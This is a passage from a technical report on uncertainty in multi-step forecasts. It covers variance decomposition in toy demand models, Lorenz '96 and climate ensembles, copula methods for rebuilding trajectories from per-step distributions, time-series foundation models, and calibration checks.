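or 11 per cent of a total of 9. Without the correction, the share would be 15 per cent. With only five runs per group, the group means would be expected to vary by 1.0 + 8/5 = 2.6, and the uncorrected share would be 25 per cent. The error always makes the models look more different than they are. With one run per group, the forecaster can't separate the two parts at all.

More runs per group don't make up for having few groups. If the group means are roughly normal, a variance estimated from G of them has a relative standard error of √(2/(G − 1)). The figure of 1.4 would have a standard error of about 1.0 with five models and 0.45 with 20, so with five models we can conclude little more than that the variance between them is probably not very large. The corrected estimate can be negative, and forecasters usually report it as zero when it is.

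### Shares for an hour, a day and a week

The share also depends on the quantity being forecast. The shares below are for the toy process with an uncertain offset, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 and stays the same along each trajectory.

| Quantity | Variance from shocks | Variance from the offset | Offset's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand in hour 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Demand in hour 24 | 2.78 | 0.25 | 8% |
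| 24-hour total | 445 | 144 | 24% |
| 168-hour total | 4,044 | 7,056 | 64% |

The offset's share of the uncertainty in a single hour's demand shrinks at longer lead times because the effect of the shocks builds up, but its share of the uncertainty in total demand grows over longer periods because the shocks partly cancel and the offset doesn't. A utility that measured the share at hour 24 might decide a better estimate of normal demand was not worth the cost, even though the offset would cause most of the uncertainty in its weekly total.

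A source can also have a variance share of zero even though it increases the total variance. In the earlier example, the expected 24-hour total is the same whether the carry-over is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, so the variance between groups is zero. But uncertainty about the carry-over raises the variance of the total from 445 to 613, and the law of total variance counts that increase as part of the average variance within groups.

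Another method is to switch the sources on one at a time. *A Statistical Reduced Complexity Climate Model for Probabilistic Analyses and Projections* (2024) starts with uncertain parameters, then adds random changes in the state of the climate, then measurement errors and other random effects. The results can depend on the order. In the toy process, if the carry-over comes first, it adds nothing because demand never leaves its normal level without shocks, and the shocks then add 613. If the shocks come first, with the carry-over fixed at 0.8, they add 445 and the carry-over then adds 168.

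A crossed design avoids the choice of order by running every carry-over with the same set of shock sequences. Averaging over the carry-overs for each sequence gives the effect of the shocks alone, which has a variance of 545. Averaging over the sequences for each carry-over gives the effect of the carry-over alone, which is zero. The remaining variance of 68 is an interaction, because the effect of each shock sequence depends on the carry-over. It belongs to both sources, and dividing it between them requires a further convention.

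### Perturbations and model noise in Lorenz '96

In a chaotic system, the interaction can become the largest part. Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026), in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, measured it in the two-scale Lorenz '96 system, a small set of equations that meteorologists use as a stand-in for the atmosphere. The system has eight slow, large-scale variables arranged in a ring, and each is coupled to 32 fast, small-scale ones. With the settings in the study, the large-scale variables follow

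dX(k)/dt = −X(k−1) [X(k−2) − X(k+1)] − X(k) + 20 − U(k),

where U(k) is the sum of the 32 fast variables attached to X(k). One unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather.

The full system plays the part of reality. The forecast models contain only the eight large-scale variables, so they have to estimate U(k) from X(k), much as a weather model has to estimate the effect of plumes smaller than its grid. Kühbacher and colleagues compared several ways of doing so:

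- A cubic curve gives one value of U for each value of X.
- A Bayesian version draws the four coefficients of the cubic from their posterior distribution and keeps them for the whole run.
- A third scheme adds noise to the cubic. The noise is an AR(1) process, like the toy process for demand, so it persists from one step to the next.
- Normalizing flows, a type of neural network that learns a whole probability distribution, draw U at random given X. The researchers tried them with independent and with persistent noise.

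They took 300 starting states from a long run of the full system, spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent. They made 20 copies of each state and added a small random perturbation to each copy, with a standard deviation 5 per cent of the long-run standard deviation, to represent errors in measuring the current state. They then ran each copy with 20 realisations of the model's noise, or 20 coefficient draws in the Bayesian case, giving 120,000 runs for each scheme with a random element.

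Write X(i,j,m) for the forecast of one variable from starting state i, perturbation j and model realisation m. At each lead time, the variance splits into three parts:

- V(start) is the variance over j of the mean over m, averaged over i.
- V(model) is the variance over m of the mean over j, averaged over i.
- The interaction is the total variance over j and m, averaged over i, minus V(start) and V(model).

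This is a crossed design within each starting state. The second part is meaningful only if realisation m uses the same random numbers for all 20 perturbations. Natural variability is not one of the parts because Kühbacher and colleagues use that idea for the system's long-run spread, which is the same for every forecast. This report's definition depends on the information available, so the perturbations and the noise would both count as natural variability, and only the coefficient draws represent estimation uncertainty.

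The coefficient draws added almost no early spread. The training run had 600,000 time steps, enough to estimate the coefficients so precisely that the Bayesian curves look like a single line when plotted. The draws added noticeable spread only after about three time units, when chaos had amplified the tiny differences between them. The cubic still misses most of what the fast variables do, because the same X is compatible with many values of U, but the posterior for the coefficients doesn't include that error. Both the plain and the Bayesian cubic gave ensembles with too little spread for their errors. After five time units, their average forecasts had errors of about 5.3, slightly worse than the 5.07 from always forecasting the long-run mean.

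Persistent noise made the spread grow faster because persistent errors in U push the forecast in the same direction for a while, as a constant offset does in the toy process, whereas independent errors largely cancel from one step to the next. The spread grew fastest in the cubic with persistent noise and in a flow that had learned the persistence during training. When Kühbacher and colleagues compared each ensemble's spread with the error of its mean, these two schemes were among the best calibrated, and by three time units only they were still close to the right spread.

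Models with more accurate average forecasts did not always have better-calibrated spread. After five time units, the standard flow had an error of 4.69 with either kind of noise, compared with 4.83 for the simple cubic with persistent noise. But at shorter lead times the flow was much better calibrated with persistent noise than with independent noise, and by two time units the cubic with persistent noise was slightly better calibrated than any flow.

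The perturbations changed how fast the spread grew, but not the level it eventually reached. Runs of the full system from nearly identical states moved apart exponentially for about two time units. Their distance levelled off after three or four, when they were as far apart as states picked at random from the system's long-run behaviour. No perturbation or noise can push the spread much beyond that level. If a forecast model's own long-run variability is too small, its spread will eventually be too small however the forecaster designs the ensemble. All the simplified models in the study had this fault slightly.

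In the models with noise, the interaction grew larger than both other parts after one to two time units. At first, a run's noise predicts where it will go whichever perturbation it started from. Later, two runs with identical noise but slightly different starts end up unrelated, so neither the start nor the noise alone predicts anything. Removing only the perturbations or only the noise would then leave nearly the full spread. A small V(start) at a lead time of 15 days is therefore not evidence that the starting state didn't matter, and the same is true of V(model) and the noise.

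The formulas do not correct for the number of runs, which matters most at this late stage. When all 400 runs from one starting state behave like independent draws, the mean of 20 of them still has a twentieth of the variance of a single run. V(start) and V(model) therefore each level off at about 5 per cent of the total variance, although their true values are close to zero. The study plots standard deviations, so a part with 5 per cent of the variance appears as 22 per cent of the total standard deviation.

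Operational forecasters usually don't have the computing power for 400 runs from one state, so they give each perturbed state its own noise, which mixes the two sources. Kühbacher and colleagues tried this with 20 runs per state and found almost the same total spread and calibration, so a forecaster who doesn't need to separate the sources loses little by mixing them. The researchers caution that the numbers may not carry over to real weather models. Lorenz '96 has nearly normal statistics, which makes it easier for simple schemes such as the cubic to do well.

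### Partitioning climate projections

Climate scientists have divided variance this way since Hawkins and Sutton published their partition in 2009 and 2011. *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (Gruber, Funk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as separating internal variability, model uncertainty and scenario uncertainty, which comes from not knowing future emissions. Hawkins and Sutton estimated each model's response to emissions and other outside influences by fitting a smooth curve over time. The fluctuations around the curves measure internal variability, the climate scientists' term for natural variability that arises within the climate system. Differences between the models' curves measure model uncertainty, and differences between emission scenarios measure scenario uncertainty.

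Watson-Parris (2020), in *Machine learning for weather and climate are worlds apart*, applied the method to temperature projections from CMIP6, an international comparison of climate models. Internal variability was the largest source of spread for the first 10 years, then model uncertainty, and eventually scenario uncertainty. This order depends on the variable being predicted. According to Geogdzhayev, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *An EOF-Based Emulator of Means and Covariances of Monthly Climate Fields*, internal variability dominates for over a decade for regional temperature, but for much longer for regional precipitation. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022) found that it dominates throughout the 21st century for precipitation extremes, but only in the near term for temperature extremes. Better models would noticeably narrow the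 projections of temperature extremes from the 2030s or 2040s.

A smooth curve through a single run has the same weakness as a group with one run. If a slow natural swing raises temperatures for 30 years, the curve bends upwards and the swing counts as part of the model's response. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* therefore recommends a single-model large ensemble (an initial-condition ensemble with many runs) for every future climate model. The average of the runs estimates the response, and the differences between them estimate natural variability.

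Gruber and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *Environmetrics*, set out the statistics of such an ensemble. They write the value in run i at place s and time t as

Y(i,s,t) = ψ(s,t) + ϑ(i,s,t),

where ψ is the part that all runs share, including any bias of the model, and ϑ is the natural variability of that run. Subtracting one run from another removes ψ. If the runs are independent and have the same variance σ², the squared difference between two runs has an expected value of 2σ². Two runs that give 3 and 1 millimetres a day, for instance, supply an estimate of (3 − 1)²/2 = 2 for the variance. One pair is a very noisy basis for an estimate, so the researchers pooled 25 pairs from a 50-run ensemble and smoothed the results over months, places and altitudes.

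They applied this to the water balance of Spain and Portugal, defined as precipitation minus potential evaporation. The standard deviation of the monthly values was about 1.59 millimetres a day at the baseline and barely changed between 1991 and 2020. It was about half the annual average in July and August, because rain is rare then, and 32 to 40 per cent above average from November to February.

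Subtraction cancels the model's bias but not errors in its variability. To check for such errors, Gruber and colleagues removed systematic differences and then replaced one run in each pair with ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past conditions from observations and a weather model. The seasonal and geographical patterns matched well. The standard deviation from the mixed pairs fell from 1.527 in 1991 to 1.465 in 2020, and the researchers describe the difference from the model as minor.

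The check is less sensitive than it looks, however, because half of the variance in each mixed pair still comes from the climate model. Without the model's half, the reconstruction's standard deviation is about 1.47 in 1991, which is 7 per cent below the model's, and about 1.33 in 2020, which is 16 per cent below. This rough calculation assumes that the researchers removed the systematic differences completely, and it rests on a single 30-year history, but it suggests that the model overstates recent natural variability by more than the published comparison implies.

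With several such ensembles, climate scientists can estimate natural variability and model uncertainty together. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* for five conventional climate models, which solve physical equations, and five machine-learned ones, including one hybrid. All the models used the same observed sea temperatures, so the comparison covers only the atmosphere's natural variability given those temperatures. Landsberg and colleagues note that the usual formula overstates model uncertainty in small samples. The last column below applies the simple correction for five runs per model to their figures for monthly temperature over land.

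| Models | Natural variability (K²) | Variance between models (K²) | The same after correction (K²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.84 | 2.18 | 1.6 |
| Machine-learned | 2.37 | 0.73 | 0.3 |

Sampling noise accounts for about two thirds of the apparent disagreement between the machine-learned models and a quarter of that between the conventional ones. Landsberg and colleagues report that their own, more elaborate correction also lowers the estimates but doesn't change which set of models has the larger disagreement.

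The machine-learned models probably agree so closely because they all learned to imitate ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, including its seasonal cycle. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right. When the researchers raised sea temperatures by 2 degrees, beyond anything in the training data, the variance between these models roughly doubled to 1.42, and some of their responses were physically implausible. The uncertainty range for that figure, 0.78 to 1.70, includes the results of leaving out one model at a time, so a single model may account for much of the increase.

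Averaging over longer periods changes the shares again. For monthly temperature, the spread among the conventional models is about as large as natural variability, partly because their seasonal cycles differ. In annual averages, which remove the seasonal cycle, natural variability is larger.

### Why outcomes do not verify the split

Landsberg and colleagues also compared both sets of models with ERA5. The pooled distribution from the conventional models was too wide, and the one from the machine-learned models was slightly too narrow. This comparison measures only the total spread, so it doesn't show whether a distribution is too wide because the models disagree too much, because each model varies too much, or because both are slightly off.

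Observed trends raise the same difficulty. In an abstract for *Climate Variability vs. Forced Change*, a 2026 European Geosciences Union session, Kuchar and colleagues report that winter winds over the North Atlantic strengthened between 1951 and 2014, while climate models show only a very weak trend. The models may respond too little to human emissions or have too little slow natural variability, and the single observed history fits both explanations. The abstract does not rule out errors in the observations either.

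Outcomes can sometimes show how much spread each source contributes. For example, two analysts forecast a utility's hourly demand, and both give each hour the same normal distribution, with a variance of 1.25. The first attributes 1.00 of the variance to independent shocks and 0.25 to an unknown constant offset in the model. The second attributes 0.25 to shocks and 1.00 to the offset. Their forecasts of the 24-hour total have variances of 168 and 582, so a record of daily totals would soon fit one forecast better than the other.

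The third analyst agrees with the first about every number for a single day but thinks the offset comes from the weather and changes daily, so this analyst counts the whole 1.25 as natural variability. A single day's total can't show which of the two is right, but a series of totals can, because a model error would make the forecasts miss in the same direction day after day, while an offset from the weather would change direction.

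Even a long series shows only the size of this utility's error. It can't show whether 0.25 was a reasonable variance for that error before anyone had seen the data, because the variance describes the range of errors that were possible. To check it, the analyst would need many similar utilities with separately fitted models, or artificial data for which the right answer is known.

### Splits from neural networks

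Machine-learning researchers often estimate the split from an ensemble of neural networks, each of which outputs a mean and a variance. They report the average of the variances as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the means as epistemic uncertainty. This applies the law of total variance, with each trained network as a group. The labels are correct only if the disagreement among the networks matches the forecaster's actual uncertainty about the process.

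In *Position*, an error shared by the networks was wrongly counted as aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if the noise has variance 1 and every network's mean is off by 0.5 in the same direction, a network that learns its variance from the squared errors will estimate 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. Because the networks all predict the same mean, the epistemic estimate is zero and the whole 1.25 counts as aleatoric. Single-step intervals may still contain the outcome about as often as they should, so a calibration check might not expose the mistake.

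The test in *Position* described earlier, with 20 datasets and 10 random starts for each, is a nested design. The variance between starts on the same dataset measures the randomness of training, and the variance between datasets measures the effect of limited data. *Position* and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) both state that an ordinary deep ensemble captures only training randomness, but the second paper finds that this is often larger than the effect of limited data. Leaving it out may therefore matter less than *Position* implies, although this finding doesn't address errors that all the networks share.

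In some applications, the networks hardly differ. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks for data made up of points and links, and found that the epistemic part fell almost to zero while the aleatoric part stayed fairly large. The ensembles scored modestly better than single networks, but nearly all of the gain came from more accurate predictions rather than better estimates of uncertainty.

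Another common complaint is that the two estimates rise and fall together. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), their rank correlation reached 91 per cent for one model. A high correlation suggests that the estimates may not be separating the two sources, but it doesn't prove this, because the true quantities can also be correlated, as in the earlier example of an estimated mean.

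Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, addressed this by taking the inputs from 13 real datasets and generating the outcomes themselves, using random functions and noise of known kinds. They could therefore calculate both the noise variance and the uncertainty that a perfect Bayesian would have about the function. They added the squared gap between a method's prediction and the best possible one to the Bayesian's uncertainty, so that the method's own bias counts as epistemic uncertainty. They tested 17 methods on 312 such tasks, each repeated 10 times.

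The methods' rankings of inputs by aleatoric uncertainty correlated with the true ranking at 0.42 to 0.86. For epistemic uncertainty, the correlations were 0.16 to 0.69. Two Gaussian process methods did best on both. Every method tracked the perfect Bayesian's uncertainty better than the measure that includes bias, which supports the criticism in *Position*.

Neural ensembles did better on correlation. The true noise variance and the perfect Bayesian's uncertainty had an average rank correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the two estimates from a standard ensemble of networks. One tree-based method's estimates had a correlation of 1.00, meaning that they ranked cases identically. However, the methods with the least excess correlation were not necessarily the ones closest to the truth.

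When the correct epistemic values are unknown, researchers often test estimates by checking whether they are higher for unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and tested whether the epistemic estimates could be used to identify red ones. The methods ranked in nearly the same order as in the direct test. When the researchers compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the match largely disappeared. Success at this task therefore depends on how the inputs are unfamiliar, and does not establish that an epistemic estimate is correct.

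For safety-critical uses, *Position* recommends treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately on data the networks have not seen. The benchmark gives little reason to trust the estimates more than that, especially for forecasts over many steps. Its tasks involve single predictions, so they don't test whether a method accounts for an error persisting for 24 hours. They also compare only rankings, and a method could rank every input correctly while reporting an epistemic variance ten times too small.

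## Rebuilding dependence from separate distributions for each step

The tank operator may receive a forecast as 24 separate hourly distributions instead of a set of trajectories. Some forecasting models produce only separate distributions. A quantile model, for instance, predicts the values that demand has a 10, 20 or 90 per cent chance of staying below. Forecasters may train one such model for each lead time, or a single model that outputs the quantiles for all lead times.

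Other forecasters start with trajectories but lose the connections between steps when they correct them. Weather ensembles usually have systematic errors, such as too little spread, so meteorologists recalibrate them. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, point out that forecasters frequently do this separately for each weather variable, location and lead time. A common method fits a normal distribution for each lead time, with a mean and variance that depend linearly on the ensemble's mean and variance, respectively. If the forecaster then draws new values from each distribution separately, those for 7 a.m. have no connection with those for 8 a.m.

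Recalibration can therefore improve the forecast of each value and still make the forecast worse as a whole. Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, recalibrated 48-hour wind forecasts for 129 German stations. This improved the average score at individual stations by about 13 per cent but worsened the variogram score, which measures how well a forecast reproduces the differences between pairs of values. Here the pairs were stations, but the same problem can occur with pairs of lead times.

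### Marginals plus a copula

To restore the dependence, forecasters rely on a theorem that Abe Sklar published in 1959. A forecaster can express any value of demand as a probability level, which is the share of that hour's forecast distribution at or below the value. Demand at the 90th percentile has a level of 0.9 in a quiet hour and in a busy one. A copula is the joint distribution of these levels over all the hours. Sklar's theorem states that every joint distribution F has a copula C for which

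F(y₁, …, y_H) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_H(y_H)),

where F_h is the marginal distribution for step h. In plain words, the marginals specify how high or low demand may be in each hour, the copula specifies which hours tend to be high together, and the two determine the joint distribution completely.

Conversely, any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution, so a forecaster can take the marginals from one source and the copula from another. In Kley-Holsteg and Ziel's test, the aligned, alternating and independent versions of the forecast had the same marginals but different copulas.

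### The Gaussian copula

One way to get a copula is to estimate it from past forecasts. Schefzik and colleagues credit Pinson and colleagues, who worked on wind power, with an early use of the Gaussian copula across consecutive lead times in 2009. For hourly demand, the forecaster takes these steps:

1. For each past forecast, find the probability level of the observed demand at every lead time.
2. Convert each level to a normal score, as in the Model Conditional Processor. A level of 0.9 becomes 1.28.
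3. Calculate the correlation between the scores at each pair of lead times, using all the past forecasts.
4. Draw 24 standard normal values with these correlations.
5. Convert each value back to a probability level, and read off that percentile of the new forecast for the hour. If the draw is 1.0 for 7 a.m. and 0.5 for 8 a.m., the trajectory takes the 84th percentile at 7 and the 69th at 8.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each trajectory.

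The method assumes that the scores are jointly normal, but demand itself can have any distribution.

A short record has too little data to estimate a separate correlation for each of the 276 pairs of hours, so some forecasters assume that the correlations follow a simple pattern. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) sets the correlation between steps h and k to ρ^|h−k|, so only ρ has to be estimated. In the main version of the method, ρ is the correlation between successive values of the series itself.

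This shortcut works well for the toy process. Successive values have a correlation of 0.8, which gives the 24-hour total a standard deviation of 21.4, close to the correct 21.1. The shortcut can fail when the series has a predictable pattern. Suppose actual demand is the toy process plus a smooth daily cycle that peaks about 7 units above its average. Successive hours of demand then have a correlation of 0.95, mostly because the cycle changes slowly. But the hourly forecasts already include the cycle, so ρ should describe only the deviations from it and remain 0.8. Setting ρ to 0.95 raises the total's standard deviation to 32 and its chance of exceeding the mean by more than 30 from 7.8 to 17 per cent. The operator would then postpone the repair unnecessarily. The six-step procedure avoids this error because it measures past demand relative to the forecasts.

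### Borrowing the rank order

The other two methods need no formula for the copula. Clark and colleagues introduced the Schaake shuffle in 2004 for forecasts of rainfall and temperature. To make M trajectories of hourly demand, the forecaster selects M past days and ranks their observed demand within each hour. The forecaster then takes M values from each hour's forecast distribution, usually at equally spaced percentiles, and assigns them to the trajectories so that their ranks match those of the past days. If the third selected day had the highest demand at 7 a.m. and the fifth highest at 8 a.m., the third trajectory gets the highest forecast value at 7 a.m. and the fifth highest at 8 a.m.

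Ensemble copula coupling, which Schefzik and colleagues developed into a general method, takes the rank order from the raw ensemble instead. Suppose the raw ensemble has four members, A to D, and two steps. Recalibration gives forecast values of 11, 12, 14 and 17 at step one, and 12, 14, 16 and 20 at step two.

| Member | Raw value at step 1 (rank) | Raw value at step 2 (rank) | Coupled value at step 1 | Coupled value at step 2 |
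|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (1st) | 14 (3rd) | 11 | 16 |
| B | 12 (3rd) | 13 (2nd) | 14 | 14 |
| C | 11 (2nd) | 12 (1st) | 12 | 12 |
| D | 15 (4th) | 18 (4th) | 17 | 20 |

Member A had the lowest raw value at step one and the third lowest at step two, so it receives the lowest calibrated value at step one (11) and the third lowest at step two (16).

Suppose a tank runs dry when the two-step total exceeds 29. Only member D's total does, so the estimated chance is 25 per cent. Leaving the calibrated values in ascending order would give totals of 23, 26, 30 and 37, and a chance of 50 per cent. Pairing them independently would give a chance of 44 per cent, because 7 of the 16 possible pairs exceed 29.

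The method preserves the ranks but not the ordinary correlation between the steps. In this example, the rank correlation stays at 0.4, while the ordinary correlation falls from 0.82 to 0.70 because recalibration changes the gaps between the values.

### What each method assumes

All three methods take the dependence between steps from another source, and that dependence has to suit the day of the forecast. The Gaussian copula assumes that dependence is stable. If forecast errors persist longer in a heatwave than in ordinary weather, correlations averaged over the whole year will make the forecast's runs of high demand too short during a heatwave.

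A Gaussian copula also assumes that when one hour is extreme, the chance that a second hour is extreme falls towards zero as the threshold rises, however strong the correlation (short of perfect). *Foundation Model Forecasts* suggests a Student-t copula where joint extremes matter. Its degrees of freedom control how often extremes coincide. With four degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.8, the chance of a second extreme hour stays near one half however high the threshold.

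The past days used in the Schaake shuffle should resemble the day being forecast. If the M past days come from the whole year, summer days will rank high in nearly every hour and winter days low, so each trajectory will keep nearly the same rank throughout the day. The forecaster already knows the season, so this overstates the uncertainty about the day's total. Selecting days of the same season and type reduces the problem. *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) presents a version that selects past dates on which the raw ensemble resembled the current one. However, narrower selection leaves fewer days to choose from, and the method needs one past day for each member.

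Ensemble copula coupling adapts to the current situation because it takes its ranks from a new raw ensemble each time. It assumes that the members are interchangeable and that the model represents dependence realistically. Schefzik and colleagues expect realistic dependence from weather models, which solve the equations of atmospheric physics, but still advise checking the ensemble's dependence against observations. If a river model makes floods pass too quickly in every run, the coupled members will have the same fault, even if recalibration has corrected the distribution for each step.

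Ties are another weakness, because the method ranks raw members with the same value at random. Suppose 30 of 50 raw members forecast no rain in a given hour, but only 20 should be dry after recalibration. Ten of the dry members, chosen at random, then receive rain. Choosing them separately each hour will produce showers that start and stop without any physical reason.

The size of the problem can also determine which method to use. Schefzik and colleagues describe a weather forecast with five variables at 500 × 500 grid points, ten heights and 72 lead times, or 900 million values. Nobody could estimate all the correlations between them, but the two reordering methods only have to sort each set of values.

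A utility whose model gives only quantiles has no raw ensemble. It could still take the rank order from a simpler model that simulates trajectories, such as an autoregression, and use its own more accurate quantiles as the marginals.

### How the methods compare on weather forecasts

Neither of the two reordering methods has clearly outperformed the other in comparisons. *Multivariate discrete copulas, with applications in probabilistic weather forecasting* (2015) reports that an early study by Wilks favoured the Schaake shuffle in many settings, but the raw ensemble in that study had only 11 members, which is a disadvantage for ensemble copula coupling. According to *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022), later comparisons often found that the two methods performed similarly.

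Lakatos compared the methods using a 50-member European ensemble and nine months of observations. The table shows the results for dependence between 24 stations. Positive figures mean better scores than the reference, a version of the Schaake shuffle that selects past dates to fit the current marginals.

| Method | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble copula coupling, equally spaced percentiles | +0.7% | −0.3% |
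| Ensemble copula coupling, random draws | −0.1% | −3.1% |
| Schaake shuffle, random past dates | −0.8% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian copula, equally spaced percentiles | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Gaussian copula, random draws | −2.1% | −1.6% |
| No reordering | −7.8% | −9.5% |

Omitting the reordering worsens the forecast far more than choosing a slightly inferior method. How the forecaster takes values from the marginals matters about as much as the source of the dependence, since equally spaced percentiles beat random draws with the same copula. Lakatos describes the last row as the independent case, but it may not be, because it uses the same equally spaced percentiles at each station, and these would be aligned across stations if they stayed in ascending order.

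Lakatos also proposes a method that searches for a better rank order. It starts from past observations, tries 50,000 swaps of two ranks, and keeps each swap that improves the scores of past forecasts. In separate tests on wind and temperature, the method improved on the reference by 1.1 to 2.0 per cent in energy score and by 5.5 to 8.0 per cent in variogram score. The search optimises the same two scores the study reports, so these gains may not carry over fully to other measures or to a user's decisions. All these results concern dependence between places at a single lead time.

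### What time-series foundation models provide

Forecasters increasingly use time-series foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on many different series so that they can forecast a new one without further training. *Foundation Model Forecasts* classifies 53 models published up to October 2025 by the richest type of output each one gives. Of these, 28 give only point forecasts, 14 give quantiles or another distribution for each step, and 11 give trajectories.

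Several leading developers have moved from sample paths to quantiles. Amazon's original Chronos generated sample paths, but its successors Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 output quantiles for each step, which their developers found faster and more accurate. Toto made the same change between versions 1.0 and 2.0. According to *PathFM*, which describes the field as of autumn 2026, Google's TimesFM-3 and the newer t0-gamma, QiYao-M and EXAONE 1.0 also give only quantiles for each step. Among the pretrained models the paper compares, Sundial generates paths for one series at a time, and PathFM generates joint paths for several series.

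In principle, a forecaster can still simulate trajectories recursively with a quantile model, but this takes one run of the network for every step of every trajectory, or 24,000 runs for 1,000 trajectories of 24 hourly steps. Baron and colleagues' copula needs only one run. On 4,227 daily series with a 14-day horizon, it was 3.7 times faster than recursive simulation for Chronos-Bolt, 72 times for TiRex and 100 times for TimesFM. Its trajectories usually had comparable or better variogram scores than the recursive ones. The distributions for single steps often improved too, probably because early errors no longer affected later steps.

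*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the copula by giving every method the same values at each step and changing only how those values were joined into paths. The paper tested Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 on 14 forecasting tasks. With 100 paths, a Gaussian copula with correlation ρ^|h−k| between steps h and k improved the variogram score for pairs of steps by 21.6 per cent over independent steps, and the Schaake shuffle improved it by 20.1 per cent. The energy score improved by only 2.7 and 1.8 per cent, respectively.

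A fixed high value of ρ gave much of the benefit of estimating ρ from each series. This is convenient, but it may also mean that the scores are not very sensitive to ρ, even though raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.95 in the toy process more than doubles the chance of a large total.

*PathFM* compared quantile models with models that generate paths on 94 tasks, using 32 paths per forecast. Its path score combines six measures, including the accuracy of forecast totals, maxima and first crossing times. A naive forecast that repeats the previous seasonal cycle scores zero, and higher scores are better. The fitted copula uses a single parameter ρ for each series, estimated from the forecast errors in four past windows.

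| Model | Independent steps | Fitted Gaussian copula | Model's own paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.487 | 0.524 | – |
| Chronos-2 | 0.470 | 0.508 | – |
| Toto 2.0 | 0.426 | 0.477 | – |
| Sundial | – | – | 0.401 |
| PathFM, smaller version | – | – | 0.539 |

The copula has only one parameter, but it closes 45 to 72 per cent of the gap between the quantile models and PathFM. Generating paths does not guarantee a good joint forecast, since Sundial generates them and still scores lower than all three quantile models do with independent steps.

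The comparison probably understates how well the quantile models can perform. The test used nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and set any value beyond that range to the nearest of these two percentiles. No simulated hour could exceed its 90th percentile, so a threshold with a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded in each hour would never be crossed. For a normal distribution, this clipping also reduces the standard deviation by 18 per cent. Baron and colleagues instead extend the tails with exponential curves, which is better for a utility concerned about peaks but requires assuming the shape of the tail.

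The dependence is also hard to estimate when the record is short. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) identifies limited data from the user's own series as the main challenge for methods of this kind.

### Bands that cover the whole path

Some users only need limits that demand will stay within all day. A simultaneous prediction band provides these limits, because it contains the whole path with a stated probability. Joining 24 separate 95 per cent hourly intervals is not enough, since demand usually has more than a 5 per cent chance of falling outside at least one of the intervals.

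A forecaster with an ensemble can measure each trajectory's deviation from the centre of the forecast in every hour, in units of that hour's standard deviation, and record the largest. If this maximum is at most c for 95 per cent of trajectories, a band extending c standard deviations either side of the centre in every hour contains those trajectories in full.

A forecaster with only marginals can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error equally among the 24 hours. Each hourly interval then has a coverage of 99.8 per cent, and the chance that the outcome leaves the band in at least one hour is at most 5 per cent, however the hours depend on each other. For normal distributions, the band extends 3.08 standard deviations either side of the mean instead of 1.96.

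Conformal prediction sets the width of a band from past errors and needs only a point forecast. Suppose a utility has 199 past days that it did not use to fit the model. For each day, it divides each hourly error by the typical error size for that hour and records the largest result. It then sorts the 199 results and uses the 190th smallest to set the width of the band for the next day. If the 199 days and the next day are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 200 is equally probable, the next day's result is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks. The band therefore contains the whole path with a probability of at least 190/200 (95 per cent), even if the model is poor.

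Demand that changes with the seasons or drifts over the years is not exchangeable, so the guarantee may not hold. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over all days, and coverage on the hottest days could be much lower.

A band does not supply trajectories, because it assigns no probabilities to the paths inside it and includes many that would never occur, such as one that jumps from the lower limit to the upper limit every hour. *Foundation Model Forecasts* therefore treats conformal methods as unsuitable for estimating the probability of an event. At best, a band gives an upper bound on that probability. If the top of a 95 per cent band for a river stays below the dyke throughout the horizon, the chance of a flood is at most 5 per cent, but it could be 4 or 0.01 per cent.

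The bound can be too loose to use for a total. In the toy process, the upper limits of the Bonferroni band add up to 118 units above normal demand. A tank with that much in reserve would last through the repair at least 95 per cent of the time, but the joint distribution shows that 35 units would be enough.

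## Checking a multi-step ensemble against what happened

A utility can rely on its trajectories only if earlier ones agreed with the demand that followed. To check this, it needs its past ensembles, saved as issued, and the observed path for each. None of the observed paths should come from the data used to fit the model. It should check each hour separately first, because an error in the hourly distributions also distorts most checks of the whole path.

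### Rank histograms for single steps

To make a rank histogram for 7 a.m., the forecaster counts how many of the M members were below the observed demand on each past day and adds one, which gives each day a rank between 1 and M + 1. If the observation behaves like one more draw from the forecast distribution, every rank is equally likely, and a bar chart of the ranks over many days is roughly flat.

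*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) explains how to read the other shapes. A U-shaped histogram means demand often falls outside the range of the members, so the ensemble is too narrow. A hump in the middle means the ensemble is too wide. Bars that rise steadily towards the high ranks mean the forecasts are too low.

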